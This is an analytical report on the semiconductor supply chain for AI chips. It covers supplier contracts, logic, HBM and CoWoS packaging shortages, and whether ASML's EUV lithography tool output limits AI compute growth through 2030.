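The high margins also give all three memory makers a reason to build now, and much of their new space will open at about the same time, in late 2027 and 2028. They'll fill it if AI demand is still growing fast, but otherwise the memory market could repeat its 2023 slump with much more capacity.

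### Contracts that put the risk on buyers

Suppliers build more when their customers agree to pay for idle capacity. In the earlier example, a firm with average orders of 100 built only 87 units because idle capacity cost it three times as much as missing capacity. In general, a firm should add a unit of capacity only if the chance $p$ that someone will need it satisfies

$$p \ge \frac{c}{c+m},$$

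where $c$ is the loss on an idle unit and $m$ is the profit lost if the unit is missing. With $c = 3$ and $m = 1$, the firm has to be 75% sure. If customers agree to bear two-thirds of the loss on idle units, $c$ falls to 1. The firm then needs to be only 50% sure, and it builds 100.

Buyers of AI chips can take on this risk by placing orders they can't cancel or return, paying part of the price in advance, or signing contracts for several years. Orders that can't be cancelled also discourage phantom orders. *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that TSMC's managers attributed the higher budget to long-term customer commitments.

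Patel thinks Nvidia got so much of TSMC's capacity because it committed earlier than its rivals. Nvidia told TSMC how much it wanted, signed orders it couldn't cancel and may have paid deposits. TSMC then checked whether Nvidia had also secured enough memory and circuit boards to use the wafers. Google and Amazon asked later, in some cases after delays to their own chips.

Patel says Google raised its TPU orders several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic, and had to explain the change to TSMC. When demand for Google's own AI products surged later that year, it asked for more. TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026, but no more than that until 2027. Patel says he pieced this account together from supply-chain data, so the details may be wrong. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to have about 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre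 wafers by 2027.

Patel estimates that Nvidia had about $90 billion in long-term contracts by March 2026. It was also negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. The $90 billion is around ten times the supplier commitments Nvidia held in July 2022, when it had to write off over a billion dollars, so the company is taking the same kind of risk again on a much larger scale. The two figures may not count the same things, though.

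Contracts shift the risk along the supply chain but don't remove it. If Nvidia's customers stop buying, Nvidia still has to pay its suppliers. Nvidia can feel safer because its customers have contracts with their own buyers. The cloud company CoreWeave has rented out more than 98% of its compute on terms of over three years, and most of OpenAI's compute comes through five-year deals. But much of this depends on whether a few AI developers can pay. Patel recalls that suppliers refused to sign with OpenAI for about four months because it didn't have the money. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which were building for OpenAI, fell sharply. OpenAI then raised $110 billion, and the same suppliers became willing to sign again.

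Anthropic chose to commit to less compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he doesn't want to buy so much that a shortfall in revenue would bankrupt the company. Patel says that when revenue grew faster than planned, Anthropic had to look for compute at short notice and pay more for it. Suppliers can therefore build too little because developers order too little, and developers may already need more compute than they order.

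The contracts are also short compared with the life of a fab. A fab that TSMC approves in 2026 might start producing in 2028 or 2029, so a three-year contract signed in 2026 would expire just as the fab reached full output. Customers would have paid for the riskiest years of construction, but TSMC would still need buyers for the following decade.

### What a sharp fall in demand would do

Suppose that in the example above, demand grows 30% a year until year 5 and then stays at 483 units. The capacity that suppliers ordered in years 3, 4 and 5 keeps arriving. By year 8, they have 811 units of capacity, 68% more than they need, and have almost stopped ordering. If growth resumes in year 9, demand overtakes capacity again in year 11, but the next new capacity arrives in year 14.

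At first, a fall in demand would let AI developers who still had money rent chips for less, and suppliers would finish the fabs they had already started. Tunguz's *The AI Cost Stack* lists other equipment that would arrive in 2027 and 2028 whatever happened to AI revenue, including electrical transformers, turbines and fabs for storage chips. The harm to AI would come later. If demand fell in 2027, suppliers might delay new fabs until 2029 or 2030, and those fabs would not reach full output until well into the 2030s.

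Real suppliers wouldn't behave as mechanically as those in the example. TSMC could leave its later Arizona fabs unbuilt, which would make the glut smaller and the next shortage worse. Phone and computer makers, which high prices have forced to cut back, would buy some of the memory AI no longer needed and so make up for some of the memory companies' lost AI sales. TSMC would find it harder to replace its lost sales. Its phone chip sales would have to grow about 2.6 times to replace half the revenue of the segment that includes AI chips.

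Demand could fall even if the technology doesn't disappoint. SiliconANGLE argues that the boom would end if chips stopped being scarce before their owners were using them fully and earning enough from them. New factory space for memory chips and the output from TSMC's larger budgets should start to arrive around 2028. Wei expects demand to be very strong until 2029 or 2030, but said he was "not very sure" whether there would be a dip in between.

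## Which stage of AI chip production is tightest

The slowest stage of production limits how many chips AI developers can buy, and that stage has changed several times since the rush for Nvidia's H100 began in 2023. Advanced packaging held back output in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the problem was finding data centres with enough power to run the chips, and in 2026 leading-edge logic and memory are the scarcest. The time it took to fix the older shortages gives some idea of how long the present ones may last.

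### How the bottleneck moved

Packaging ran short first because few products had needed CoWoS before. At the end of 2023 TSMC could process only 13,000–16,000 CoWoS wafers a month, according to analysts' figures that Epoch AI collected. (A CoWoS wafer is a disc of the bases that hold processors and memory together. It is separate from the wafer that contains the processors.)

TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity to 35,000–40,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next quarter. Their share then dropped to 83% as new lines opened. The shortage therefore eased about two years after the rush began. Independent packaging companies such as Amkor and SPIL took some of the overflow, as TrendForce's *AI Competition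 Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes.

Data-centre power was the next constraint, and *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists it with CoWoS among those that came before the present one. It eased within about a year, partly because chips became scarcer still and partly because the big cloud companies had started securing electricity years earlier. In October 2026, Zhang reports, TSMC told investors that it had checked construction and power at American data centres and found the cloud companies well prepared. Park adds that TSMC still expects demand to exceed supply after allowing for limits on power and financing. TSMC had an interest in calming investors that day, since Asian chip shares were falling, but it would also lose money by making chips that data centres could not power.

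Logic and memory chips are still in short supply. Chiam and colleagues of SemiAnalysis wrote in March 2026 that TSMC would be unable to meet demand for another two years because it had run out of clean-room space. Memory makers are also short of clean-room space because they built few new fabs after their losses in 2023. Packaging lines could go into older buildings, but expanding logic and memory production requires new ones, so these shortages will probably last at least as long as the packaging shortage did.

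### What AI chips used up in 2025

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of logic, packaging and HBM the four designers used in 2025. Nobody publishes these figures, so Epoch worked backwards from the number of chips each company sold.

A chip uses factory capacity well before its sale, so Epoch AI counts its logic wafers about 16 weeks before the sale and its packaging about 8 weeks before. It then adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made or started but not yet sold. Companies record inventory at cost, so Epoch AI roughly estimates the number of these chips by dividing the value of the AI chip inventory by the cost of making one chip.

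The next step converts chips into wafers. Suppose a designer sells a million chips, each with two processor dies (a die is a single piece of silicon from a wafer). If 60 dies fit on a wafer, 70% of them work and 95% of packages survive assembly, the designer needs

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{60 \times 0.70 \times 0.95} \approx 50{,}000 \text{ logic wafers.}$$

The packaging yield appears here because a failed package ruins the good processors inside it. If 16 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, the same chips need

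$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{16 \times 0.95} \approx 66{,}000 \text{ CoWoS wafers.}$$

The calculation for HBM is the same, but in dollars. At 200 gigabytes per chip and $10 per gigabyte, the designer has to buy about $2.1 billion of it.

Epoch AI then estimates the world's supply of each component. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from 3- to 5-nanometre wafers by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up the result to account for TSMC's market share of about 90%. For packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' year-end capacity figures. For HBM, it uses Micron's estimates of market size. Many of these inputs are uncertain, so it runs the calculation many times with values drawn from a range and reports the median.

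| Component | World supply for chips made in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nanometres | 3.2–3.5 million | About 12% |
| CoWoS wafers | 580,000–625,000 | Over 90% |
| HBM | About $32 billion | Over 90% |

A companion dataset from Epoch AI, with slightly different timing, gives about 10% for logic, 87% for CoWoS and 90% for HBM. By either set of figures, a designer who wanted more chips in 2025 could have outbid phone makers for a small part of the logic supply, but almost no packaging or HBM was left to buy. AI chips need roughly as many packaging wafers as logic wafers, but the industry made more than five times as many logic wafers as packaging wafers.

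AI chip designers' high share of HBM and CoWoS doesn't prove that either is scarce, though. Hardly anyone else buys them, so the designers would use most of both even in a glut. Epoch AI's quarterly figures are more informative for packaging, where they compare use with capacity, than for HBM, where they compare purchases with total sales and so can't show whether factories were idle. The four designers used 84% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2025, so either smaller customers used the rest or some lines stood idle.

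SK hynix and Micron had sold out of HBM for the year, which is better evidence of a shortage. The four designers' share of HBM sales also rose from about two-thirds during 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025. Part of the rise came from American export controls, which cut off Chinese buyers in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM just before, and over a third of that quarter's supply went to buyers outside the four. The rest of the rise came mainly from Nvidia's newer chips, which carry much more memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while the newer Blackwell B300 has 288.

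These figures are estimates based on other estimates, because companies don't report sales by type of chip and TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity. Epoch AI also leaves out chips that Google and Amazon had in production, so it probably understates their use. Its estimate of Nvidia's CoWoS wafers in 2024 (187,000) is close to JP Morgan's (192,000), but its estimate for Google in 2025 is 81,000, compared with JP Morgan's 96,000. Errors of that size could affect how CoWoS ranks against HBM, but they are far too small to explain the gap between 12% and 90%.

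### Why AI's share of advanced wafers jumped

Logic capacity looked plentiful in 2025, but in Chiam and colleagues' model, AI takes just under 60% of the output of N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre family, in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The estimates for 2025 and 2026 measure different things, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that AI's use of wafers grew fivefold in a year.

Epoch AI counts all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, while SemiAnalysis counts only N3. Most AI chips in 2025 used the 5-nanometre family, but they are now moving to N3 together, including Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's latest TPUs. SemiAnalysis also counts the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI servers, which Epoch AI leaves out.

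Converting both estimates to wafers allows a rough comparison. Epoch AI's 12% for 2025 comes to about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's N3 output in 2025 at about 1.2 million wafers, so if output stays the same in 2026, AI's 60% would be about 700,000. AI also needs 5-nanometre wafers, because Nvidia will sell more Blackwell chips than Rubin chips this year. If AI uses another 400,000 of those, its total would be 1.1 million of roughly 4 million wafers, or a little over a quarter. That is more than double its 2025 share, though part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of chip.

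TSMC's 3-nanometre process (N3) ran short because AI chips moved to it from 4 nanometres between late 2025 and 2026, before most high-end phone and PC processors had moved on to 2 nanometres, according to TrendForce. Customers couldn't quickly switch to Samsung or Intel, which are behind TSMC at 3 nanometres.

In the meantime, TSMC is getting more output from its lines. Chiam and colleagues expect N3 to run above 100% of its rated capacity in the second half of 2026, with TSMC moving some steps of the process to other fabs to free up space. Supply still falls short of demand. In July an analyst asked Wei whether demand at 3 nanometres and below exceeded supply by much more than 30–50%. He wouldn't give a number but called it "a very big gap", according to TSMC's transcript. Zheng reports that by October Wei couldn't say whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising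 their requests. Park, however, reports that on the same call TSMC said it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

### What phone makers' wafers can still add

If AI uses a share $s$ of a fixed wafer supply, taking the rest would multiply its supply by at most $1/s$. That is about 1.7 times if AI starts with 60% of the wafers, but only 1.2 times if it starts with 86%. This increase is available only once, because supply already shifted to AI chips can't be shifted to them again.

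The reserve is large enough to hide a slowdown for about a year. The table assumes that N3 output grows 25% a year, the rate an analyst read from a TSMC chart for N3 and N5 together, though Wei replied that the company's plans were now bigger. It also assumes that AI's share rises from 60% to 86% in 2027 and to 100% in 2028, which is more than phone makers would accept. The last two columns show how fast AI compute grows if computing power per wafer is multiplied by 1.3 or 1.6 each year, the range used earlier.

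| Year | Growth in AI's N3 wafers | Compute, at 1.3× per wafer | Compute, at 1.6× per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.8× | 2.3× | 2.9× |
| 2028 | 1.5× | 1.9× | 2.3× |
| 2029 | 1.25× | 1.6× | 2.0× |

Compute growth falls by about 30% over two years, even though TSMC expands at a constant pace. The decline is not visible in 2027 alone.

The table is too pessimistic in one respect because it ignores N2. Phones are moving to N2 first, and AI chips will follow and can outbid them again. But a phone maker that moves from N3 to N2 still uses leading-edge wafers, so part of the apparent diversion of N3 wafers from phones to AI is just phone makers switching to N2. AI uses about a quarter of all leading-edge wafers, so in theory its supply could grow up to fourfold. Much of the remaining capacity is 5-nanometre, and TSMC has to convert the tools before it can use them to make chips designed for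 N3.

Chiam and colleagues estimated what smaller diversions would yield. They expect phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Moving 5% of those to AI would make about 100,000 more Rubin chips or 300,000 more TPUv7s, and moving 25% would make about 700,000 Rubins or 1.5 million TPUs. If the world adds 2.5 times as much AI compute in 2026 as in 2025, or about 27 million H100-equivalents, those 1.5 million TPUs would add another 3.5 million, or 13%. This would help modestly, but the chips would still need packaging and HBM.

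So far phone makers have lost share at TSMC without losing much business. Zhang reports that TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10% between the second and third quarters of 2026, even as its share of total revenue slipped. Some of that increase may come from higher prices and from Apple stocking up for new iPhones, which it does in the third quarter. Apple is also one of the hardest customers to displace. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Apple and Nvidia still get most of TSMC's advanced capacity.

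### Why HBM takes so much of a memory wafer

Memory makers can also divert wafers to AI, but Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times the wafer area of a bit of ordinary memory. The ratio is approaching four with this year's new generation, HBM4, and will be higher with the next one.

HBM gets its speed from sending data over thousands of vertical connections through the stacked chips. The connections and the circuits that serve them take up space that would otherwise store data. Makers also lose more chips, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 98% chance of success, an eight-layer stack works 85% of the time and a twelve-layer stack 78%. AI chips are moving from eight-layer stacks to twelve-layer ones. Customers are also asking for faster connections, and Nvidia's speed target for HBM4 is hard to reach at an acceptable yield.

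If people buy fewer phones and computers, memory makers could use the freed wafers to make HBM for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 7% of the world's memory, which in bits equals nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand. But HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so the freed wafers would make only about 27% more HBM. Chiam and colleagues also think a fall of 10–15% is more likely, and that memory makers have already planned for it.

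From the same figures, HBM works out to about 9% of all memory bits and a little over a fifth of memory wafers. That leaves more capacity to divert to AI in memory than at N3. But AI servers also need ordinary memory, and each server processor in Nvidia's new systems has three times as much of it as before. Moving wafers from ordinary memory to HBM therefore raises the price of memory that AI companies also buy.

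Memory makers choose between producing HBM and ordinary memory based on price. Leaving aside differences in production cost, a wafer earns the same either way when HBM sells for three times as much per gigabyte. When ordinary memory cost $3–4 a gigabyte, HBM had to sell for about $9–12 to match it. Epoch AI assumed a price of $12–15 for an older type of HBM in late 2024, so HBM was more profitable and makers moved wafers to it. With ordinary memory recently at about $12, HBM would have to sell for about $36. Newer HBM costs more than the older type, but buyers fixed its price in earlier contracts, while the price of ordinary memory has soared. Chiam and colleagues find that profit margins on ordinary memory are now close to or above those on HBM.

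Memory makers therefore have little reason to shift more wafers to HBM in 2026. Buyers will have to offer more in the contracts for 2027, but if they do, ordinary memory will become scarcer and more expensive, and HBM buyers will have to raise their offers again. AI chip designers can probably keep outbidding phone makers, but their costs will rise. HBM already made up 60% of the four designers' spending on chip components in 2025 ($31.5 billion of $52.1 billion), compared with only $7 billion for logic.

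TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) explains the HBM shortage differently. HBM has to pass Nvidia's tests before it can go into Nvidia's chips, so a memory maker with capacity may still be unable to sell to Nvidia. Nvidia certified all three makers for HBM4 in June 2026, and early estimates give SK hynix 60–70% of the orders for Rubin and Samsung 20–30%. This is evidence of which memory maker profits, but weaker evidence of how many AI chips the world can make. Certifying three suppliers instead of one should increase usable supply, and HBM that fails Nvidia's tests may still suit another designer. Certification would limit output if a supplier failed and had no other buyer for the same wafers, which is unlikely while ordinary memory is so profitable.

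For AI developers, logic is probably a tighter limit than memory on the number of chips in 2026, though memory does more to raise their cost. Ordinary memory has roughly tripled in price, but buyers with enough money can still get it, which favors AI developers over phone makers. TSMC deliberately avoids sudden price increases, and Wei told analysts that his customers couldn't survive if he charged four or five times as much. TSMC instead decides who gets N3 wafers, and even Google couldn't get all it asked for. Prices are therefore a poor guide to whether logic or memory is tighter. The difference may be small, since Chiam and colleagues expect that designers would soon run short of HBM if more N3 wafers became available.

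### Is packaging still a bottleneck?

Most analysts who followed CoWoS in the first half of 2026 thought the shortage was easing. In March, Chiam and colleagues called CoWoS "tight but easing". In April, TrendForce expected a slight easing by 2027. TechSoda cites a later TrendForce estimate that the gap between supply and demand would shrink from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

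In July, though, Wei was still complaining that packaging held back his customers. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) covered the same remarks. (OSATs are independent packaging and testing companies.) Chen found CoWoS still in short supply in September, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests TSMC sees room to charge more.

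These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A 10% gap is half the size of a 20% gap, but it still leaves some customers without supply. Wei was also answering a question about EMIB, Intel's competing packaging method, and he had a reason to welcome it as spare capacity rather than admit it was a threat. Demand may also have outgrown the forecasts, since TSMC raised its own revenue forecast in July and again in October.

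TSMC has not been slow to build either. The table shows midpoints for ranges, and its figures from 2026 on are forecasts or reported plans.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,500 | – |
| 2024 | 37,500 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 1.9× |
| 2027 | 200,000 or more | 1.5× |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3× |

The 2026 figure is TrendForce's, as reported by TechSoda. Epoch AI had used 90,000–110,000 for the same date, so expectations have risen. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports the 2027 figure as market talk, and it fits TrendForce's report that TSMC plans to add over 60%. The last figure is the least certain. It comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese news report.

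TSMC sizes its packaging capacity to match the wafers it can make. Chiam and colleagues point out that extra CoWoS lines would be useless without N3 wafers to put on them. The slower growth in the table, 1.3× in 2028, may therefore reflect the shortage of logic. If so, packaging and logic will tend to be tight at the same time, and a small mistake in TSMC's planning could make either one the limit for a few months.

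Packaging should still be the easiest of the three shortages to fix. Packaging equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive, Chen reports, while a new fab takes years. Packaging is also cheap by industry standards. TSMC spends 70–80% of its budget on advanced processes and 10–20% on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. Customers also have alternatives to TSMC. Nvidia used Amkor to package H200 chips for China, and Amazon and Google use Intel's EMIB for some of their chips. In July, though, toolmakers were still waiting for TSMC to decide who would get its orders, and they feared late deliveries. Tools ordered in autumn 2026 would arrive around mid-2027.

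Some smaller inputs are running short too. Wei said in July that TSMC lacked testing machines, because some customers' chips now need much more testing, and that power management chips were scarce because AI data centres use so many of them. TSMC makes power management chips on 90-nanometre and older processes, the same part of the industry that ran short in 2021. TrendForce also reports shortages of the special glass cloth in circuit boards and the substrates under each chip package, and says shortages of such parts have held Google back. None of these shortages is likely to last as long as the one in logic, because the parts are cheap compared with the chips they delay and AI companies can pay suppliers to make more.

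## Whether lithography tools set a ceiling for 2030

Companies can build more packaging lines and fabs if they start early enough, but every leading-edge fab needs EUV tools, and only ASML makes them. In March 2026, Patel argued that ASML will become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. This argument is the strongest case for a hard cap because it is based on the number of machines and doesn't depend on how investors will behave.

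### Counting exposures

A lithography tool prints one layer of a chip's circuitry at a time. The fab coats a wafer with a chemical that reacts to light, and the tool shines light through a stencil of the pattern onto one patch of the wafer after another. One pass over the whole wafer is called an exposure. According to Patel, a 3-nanometre wafer needs about 70 exposures. About 20 need extreme ultraviolet light, and older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can do the rest.

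Patel estimated how many EUV exposures it takes to make the Nvidia Rubin chips and their memory for a one-gigawatt data centre.

| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5-nanometre logic | 6,000 | About 14 | 0.1 million |
| Memory | 170,000 | About 5 | 0.8 million |
| All | | | 2 million |

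The wafer counts, the 20 exposures and the total are Patel's, and the other exposure figures are inferences. Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math* cites an estimate that the first version of N3 used about 25 EUV layers, 80% more than the 5-nanometre process, which implies that the 5-nanometre process used about 14. The remaining exposures in Patel's total must come from memory.

Patel assumes that a tool exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year it manages

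$$75 \times 0.9 \times 8{,}760 \approx 590{,}000 \text{ exposures},$$

so a gigawatt takes about 3.4 tools working for a year, which he rounds to 3.5. Those tools cost about $1.2 billion, and the data centre they supply costs about $50 billion.

He thinks the world's fabs already have 250–300 EUV tools. He expects ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 in 2030, bringing the total to around 700. If all of them made AI chips, they could make enough for 200 gigawatts a year, at 3.5 tools per gigawatt.

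AI companies want more than that. OpenAI's Sam Altman has talked about adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, and Elon Musk wants to put 100 gigawatts a year into space. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI. Together these come to about 256 gigawatts a year, not counting Meta, Microsoft or phones.

The 200 gigawatt figure also applies to 2031, not 2030. ASML assembles each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months. The wafers then spend months in the fab, so chips sold in 2030 would mostly come from tools that ASML delivered by about the middle of 2029. On Patel's path, that would be around 560 tools, enough for about 160 gigawatts.

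### ASML's plans since March

ASML's figures start a little lower than Patel's and rise faster. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV tools that year. It planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and was investigating another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. Patel had expected ASML to make slightly more than 100 a year only by the end of the decade.

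Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML no longer expected its planned supply to fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and was looking for ways to raise 2028 capacity by more than 30%. Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

If ASML makes 110 tools a year from 2028 on, the world will have about 755 at the end of 2030. If it keeps increasing output by 30% a year, it will make about 186 tools in 2030, and the total will reach about 865. Output that year would be nearly double what Patel expected, but the total would be only about 20% higher. Fabs will already have most of the 2030 total by the end of 2028, so a late expansion can't change the total much.

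ASML has missed this kind of target before. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, written around 2022, reports that the company aimed to be able to make 90 EUV tools a year by 2025. Its capacity in 2026 is well below that, probably because chipmakers cut their plans after the slump. Current demand could also shrink. Nordqvist's *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026) points out that interest in a future order isn't a sale and that forecasts can change before delivery. Chipmakers who fear a shortage of tools also have a reason to exaggerate their needs.

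### How fast AI compute could grow

Patel says the industry is adding roughly 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US. At that share, the world is adding about 28 gigawatts in 2026, and reaching 200 gigawatts worldwide in four years means growth of about 1.6× a year. Treating Patel's US figure as a world total would put the growth rate at about 1.8×.

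The 28 gigawatts look plausible next to another Epoch AI estimate, that running all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including servers, networking and cooling. If chip sales are multiplying, the chips sold in one more year should need almost as much power as all those sold before.

Compute grows faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. The gain per watt must be smaller than the 1.6× yearly gain per chip, since newer chips also draw more power. Epoch AI's totals allow a rough estimate. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 need about 1.5 kilowatts each. If the world adds 27 million in 2026 with 28 gigawatts, the new ones need just over 1 kilowatt each. They are one to two years newer on average, so compute per watt has improved by roughly 1.2–1.4× a year.

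If AI gets every EUV tool in the world and the gain is 1.3×, the ceiling allows AI compute to grow about 2.1× a year until 2030, compared with the 2.5× a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. AI chip output in 2030 would then be about half of what the recent trend implies, which is eight or nine months behind that trend.

The limit that tools set on AI depends more on compute per exposure than on compute per watt. The two improve together only as long as a gigawatt keeps needing 3.5 tools. A future chip could draw twice the power from the same silicon, and each tool would then support twice as many gigawatts without doubling the compute. The next table therefore uses compute per exposure, at two rates of improvement, to show how many tools AI would need if its compute kept growing 2.5× a year. In both cases, ASML makes 110 tools a year from 2028.

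| End of year | EUV tools in the world | Tools AI needs, at 1.3× per exposure | Tools AI needs, at 1.6× per exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 340 | 100 | 100 |
| 2027 | 425 | 190 | 150 |
| 2028 | 535 | 360 | 240 |
| 2029 | 645 | 700 | 370 |
| 2030 | 755 | 1,340 | 580 |

At the lower rate of improvement, AI needs two-thirds of the world's tools in 2028 and more than all of them in 2029, which agrees with Patel's dates. At the higher rate, it needs about three-quarters in 2030, so the recent trend could last until then if everyone else managed with the rest. Whether tools set a ceiling by 2030 therefore depends on the rate of improvement. As with wafers, 1.3× seems closer than 1.6× to what designers can achieve, since larger chip packages also take more exposures.

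### Changing the other inputs

The table below starts from Patel's 200 gigawatts and changes one input at a time. The growth rates cover 2026 to 2030, starting from 28 gigawatts in 2026. The last column also includes a gain of 1.3× a year in compute per watt.

| Change | Gigawatts a year | Yearly growth in power | Yearly growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1.6× | 2.1× |
| AI gets half of the tools | 100 | 1.4× | 1.8× |
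| AI gets 30% of the tools | 60 | 1.2× | 1.6× |
| Tools average 100 wafers an hour | 267 | 1.8× | 2.3× |
| A gigawatt needs 20% more exposures | 167 | 1.6× | 2.0× |
| ASML's output grows 30% a year to 2030 | 247 | 1.7× | 2.2× |
| Only tools delivered by mid-2029 count | 160 | 1.5× | 2.0× |

AI's share of the tools makes the largest difference. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) reports that AI used 20–25% of the world's EUV exposures in 2025 and that the energy data company Enverus expects about 30% by 2030. Enverus reasons that chipmakers have already promised their existing capacity to other customers, so AI will grow mainly through new tools.

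Enverus expects AI chip production of 25 gigawatts in 2030, with a range of 18–35, far below Patel's 200. Enverus seems to count only the power of the chips themselves, which would explain part of the gap. Its figure for 2023 is 1.2 gigawatts, and the 1.3 million AI chips that Nvidia sold that year drew at most 0.9 gigawatts on their own. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover everything else in the data centre, which would turn Enverus's 25 gigawatts into about 62, or roughly 30% of Patel's figure. So the two forecasts agree about the lithography machines but differ on how many of them AI will get.

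The Enverus share looks too low. By Patel's ratio, 28 gigawatts already takes nearly 100 tools in 2026, about a third of those in use. AI chip companies have been outbidding phone companies for N3 wafers, and there's no obvious reason for that to stop. AI is still unlikely to get all the tools, because other buyers would pay a lot to keep some. A share between half and three-quarters seems a reasonable guess for 2030.

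Patel left out improvements in the tools to keep his calculation simple. ASML is raising the power of its light sources from 500 watts towards 1,000, which shortens each exposure, and it sells upgrades for machines already in fabs. Its revenue from service and upgrades rose from €2.76 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to €3.29 billion in the third. The average tool would have to improve about 7.5% a year to get from 75 to 100 wafers an hour by 2030, which seems achievable. Upgrading a machine also avoids most of the wait for a new one.

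Newer chips need more exposures, though, which offsets some of the gain. Live in the Future forecasts that TSMC's 2-nanometre wafers will need 20–22 EUV layers, slightly more than its N3 wafers need now. Layer counts are rising faster in memory. According to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese transcript of ASML's July earnings call, memory makers are using more EUV layers in each new generation. If the average memory wafer went from five exposures to seven, a gigawatt would need 17% more exposures.

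ASML's newest machines, called High-NA, focus light more sharply and can sometimes print in one exposure what a standard tool prints in several. Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV* reports that Intel cut three exposures to one this way, and that the latest model can process 175 wafers an hour. ASML's figure of 65 tools a year excludes these machines, so they would raise the ceiling, but probably not by much by 2030. ASML once planned to make only about 20 a year by 2027 or 2028, and each exposure covers half the usual area, which complicates printing the very large dies in AI chips.

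Even if ASML expanded 30% every year, the average tool processed 100 wafers an hour and all of those wafers went to AI, the ceiling would be about 330 gigawatts. AI compute would then grow about 2.4× a year, slightly below the recent rate.

### Why ASML and Zeiss can't expand quickly

Patel contrasts this with electricity, where AI companies that can't get enough grid power have found alternatives such as on-site gas turbines. Many companies make turbines, and few turbine parts require as much precision as those in an EUV tool, which Patel calls the most complicated machine that people make in any volume.

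A laser hits droplets of tin three times each, and the last pulse heats them until they give off extreme ultraviolet light. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns, makes this light source. An ASML site in Connecticut makes the stage that carries the stencil, and factories in Europe make the stage that carries the wafer. The two stages accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity. Each has to be accurate to less than a nanometre because the chip's layers must line up to within about three nanometres.

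The optics come from the German company Zeiss. Glass lenses would absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so each tool uses about 18 curved mirrors, coated with many extremely thin layers. A small flaw in the coating or the curve ruins the mirror. For 60 tools a year, Zeiss and its partners make about a thousand mirrors, too few for mass production. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and says their skills take a long time to teach.

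Caution among suppliers also slows expansion. Patel said in March that Zeiss hadn't tried to expand much because it saw growth from 60 tools a year to 100 as already very fast. ASML has since raised its plans, and it can do so quickly only because it has spare capacity. According to Statementdog's transcript of the company's call, the expansions planned for 2027 and 2028 fit inside ASML's existing buildings, which may have space left over from the old plan for 90 tools a year. A further increase would depend on ASML's suppliers, as the company said on the same call, and they may have less spare capacity.

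### Ways round the shortage

Buyers could offer ASML more money for EUV tools, which account for only about 2.4% of the cost of a gigawatt. Doubling their price would barely change the total. Patel says the price of a tool is expected to reach $400 million in 2028, up from about $150 million, but that ASML has never raised it by more than the tool improved.

Patel imagines somebody paying ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten tools two years later, then selling that right to a desperate chipmaker. He doubts that ASML would agree. Such a payment would be meant to convince ASML and Zeiss that demand is real, and customers' inquiries about 2030 orders should already have helped convince them. Binding orders with deposits would be more convincing, particularly if some of the money went to Zeiss to train people and buy equipment. But money committed in 2027 would mostly buy tools that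 arrive in 2029 or later. An extra 110 tools delivered during 2030 would raise that year's total by about 15%, and most would arrive too late to make chips for 2030.

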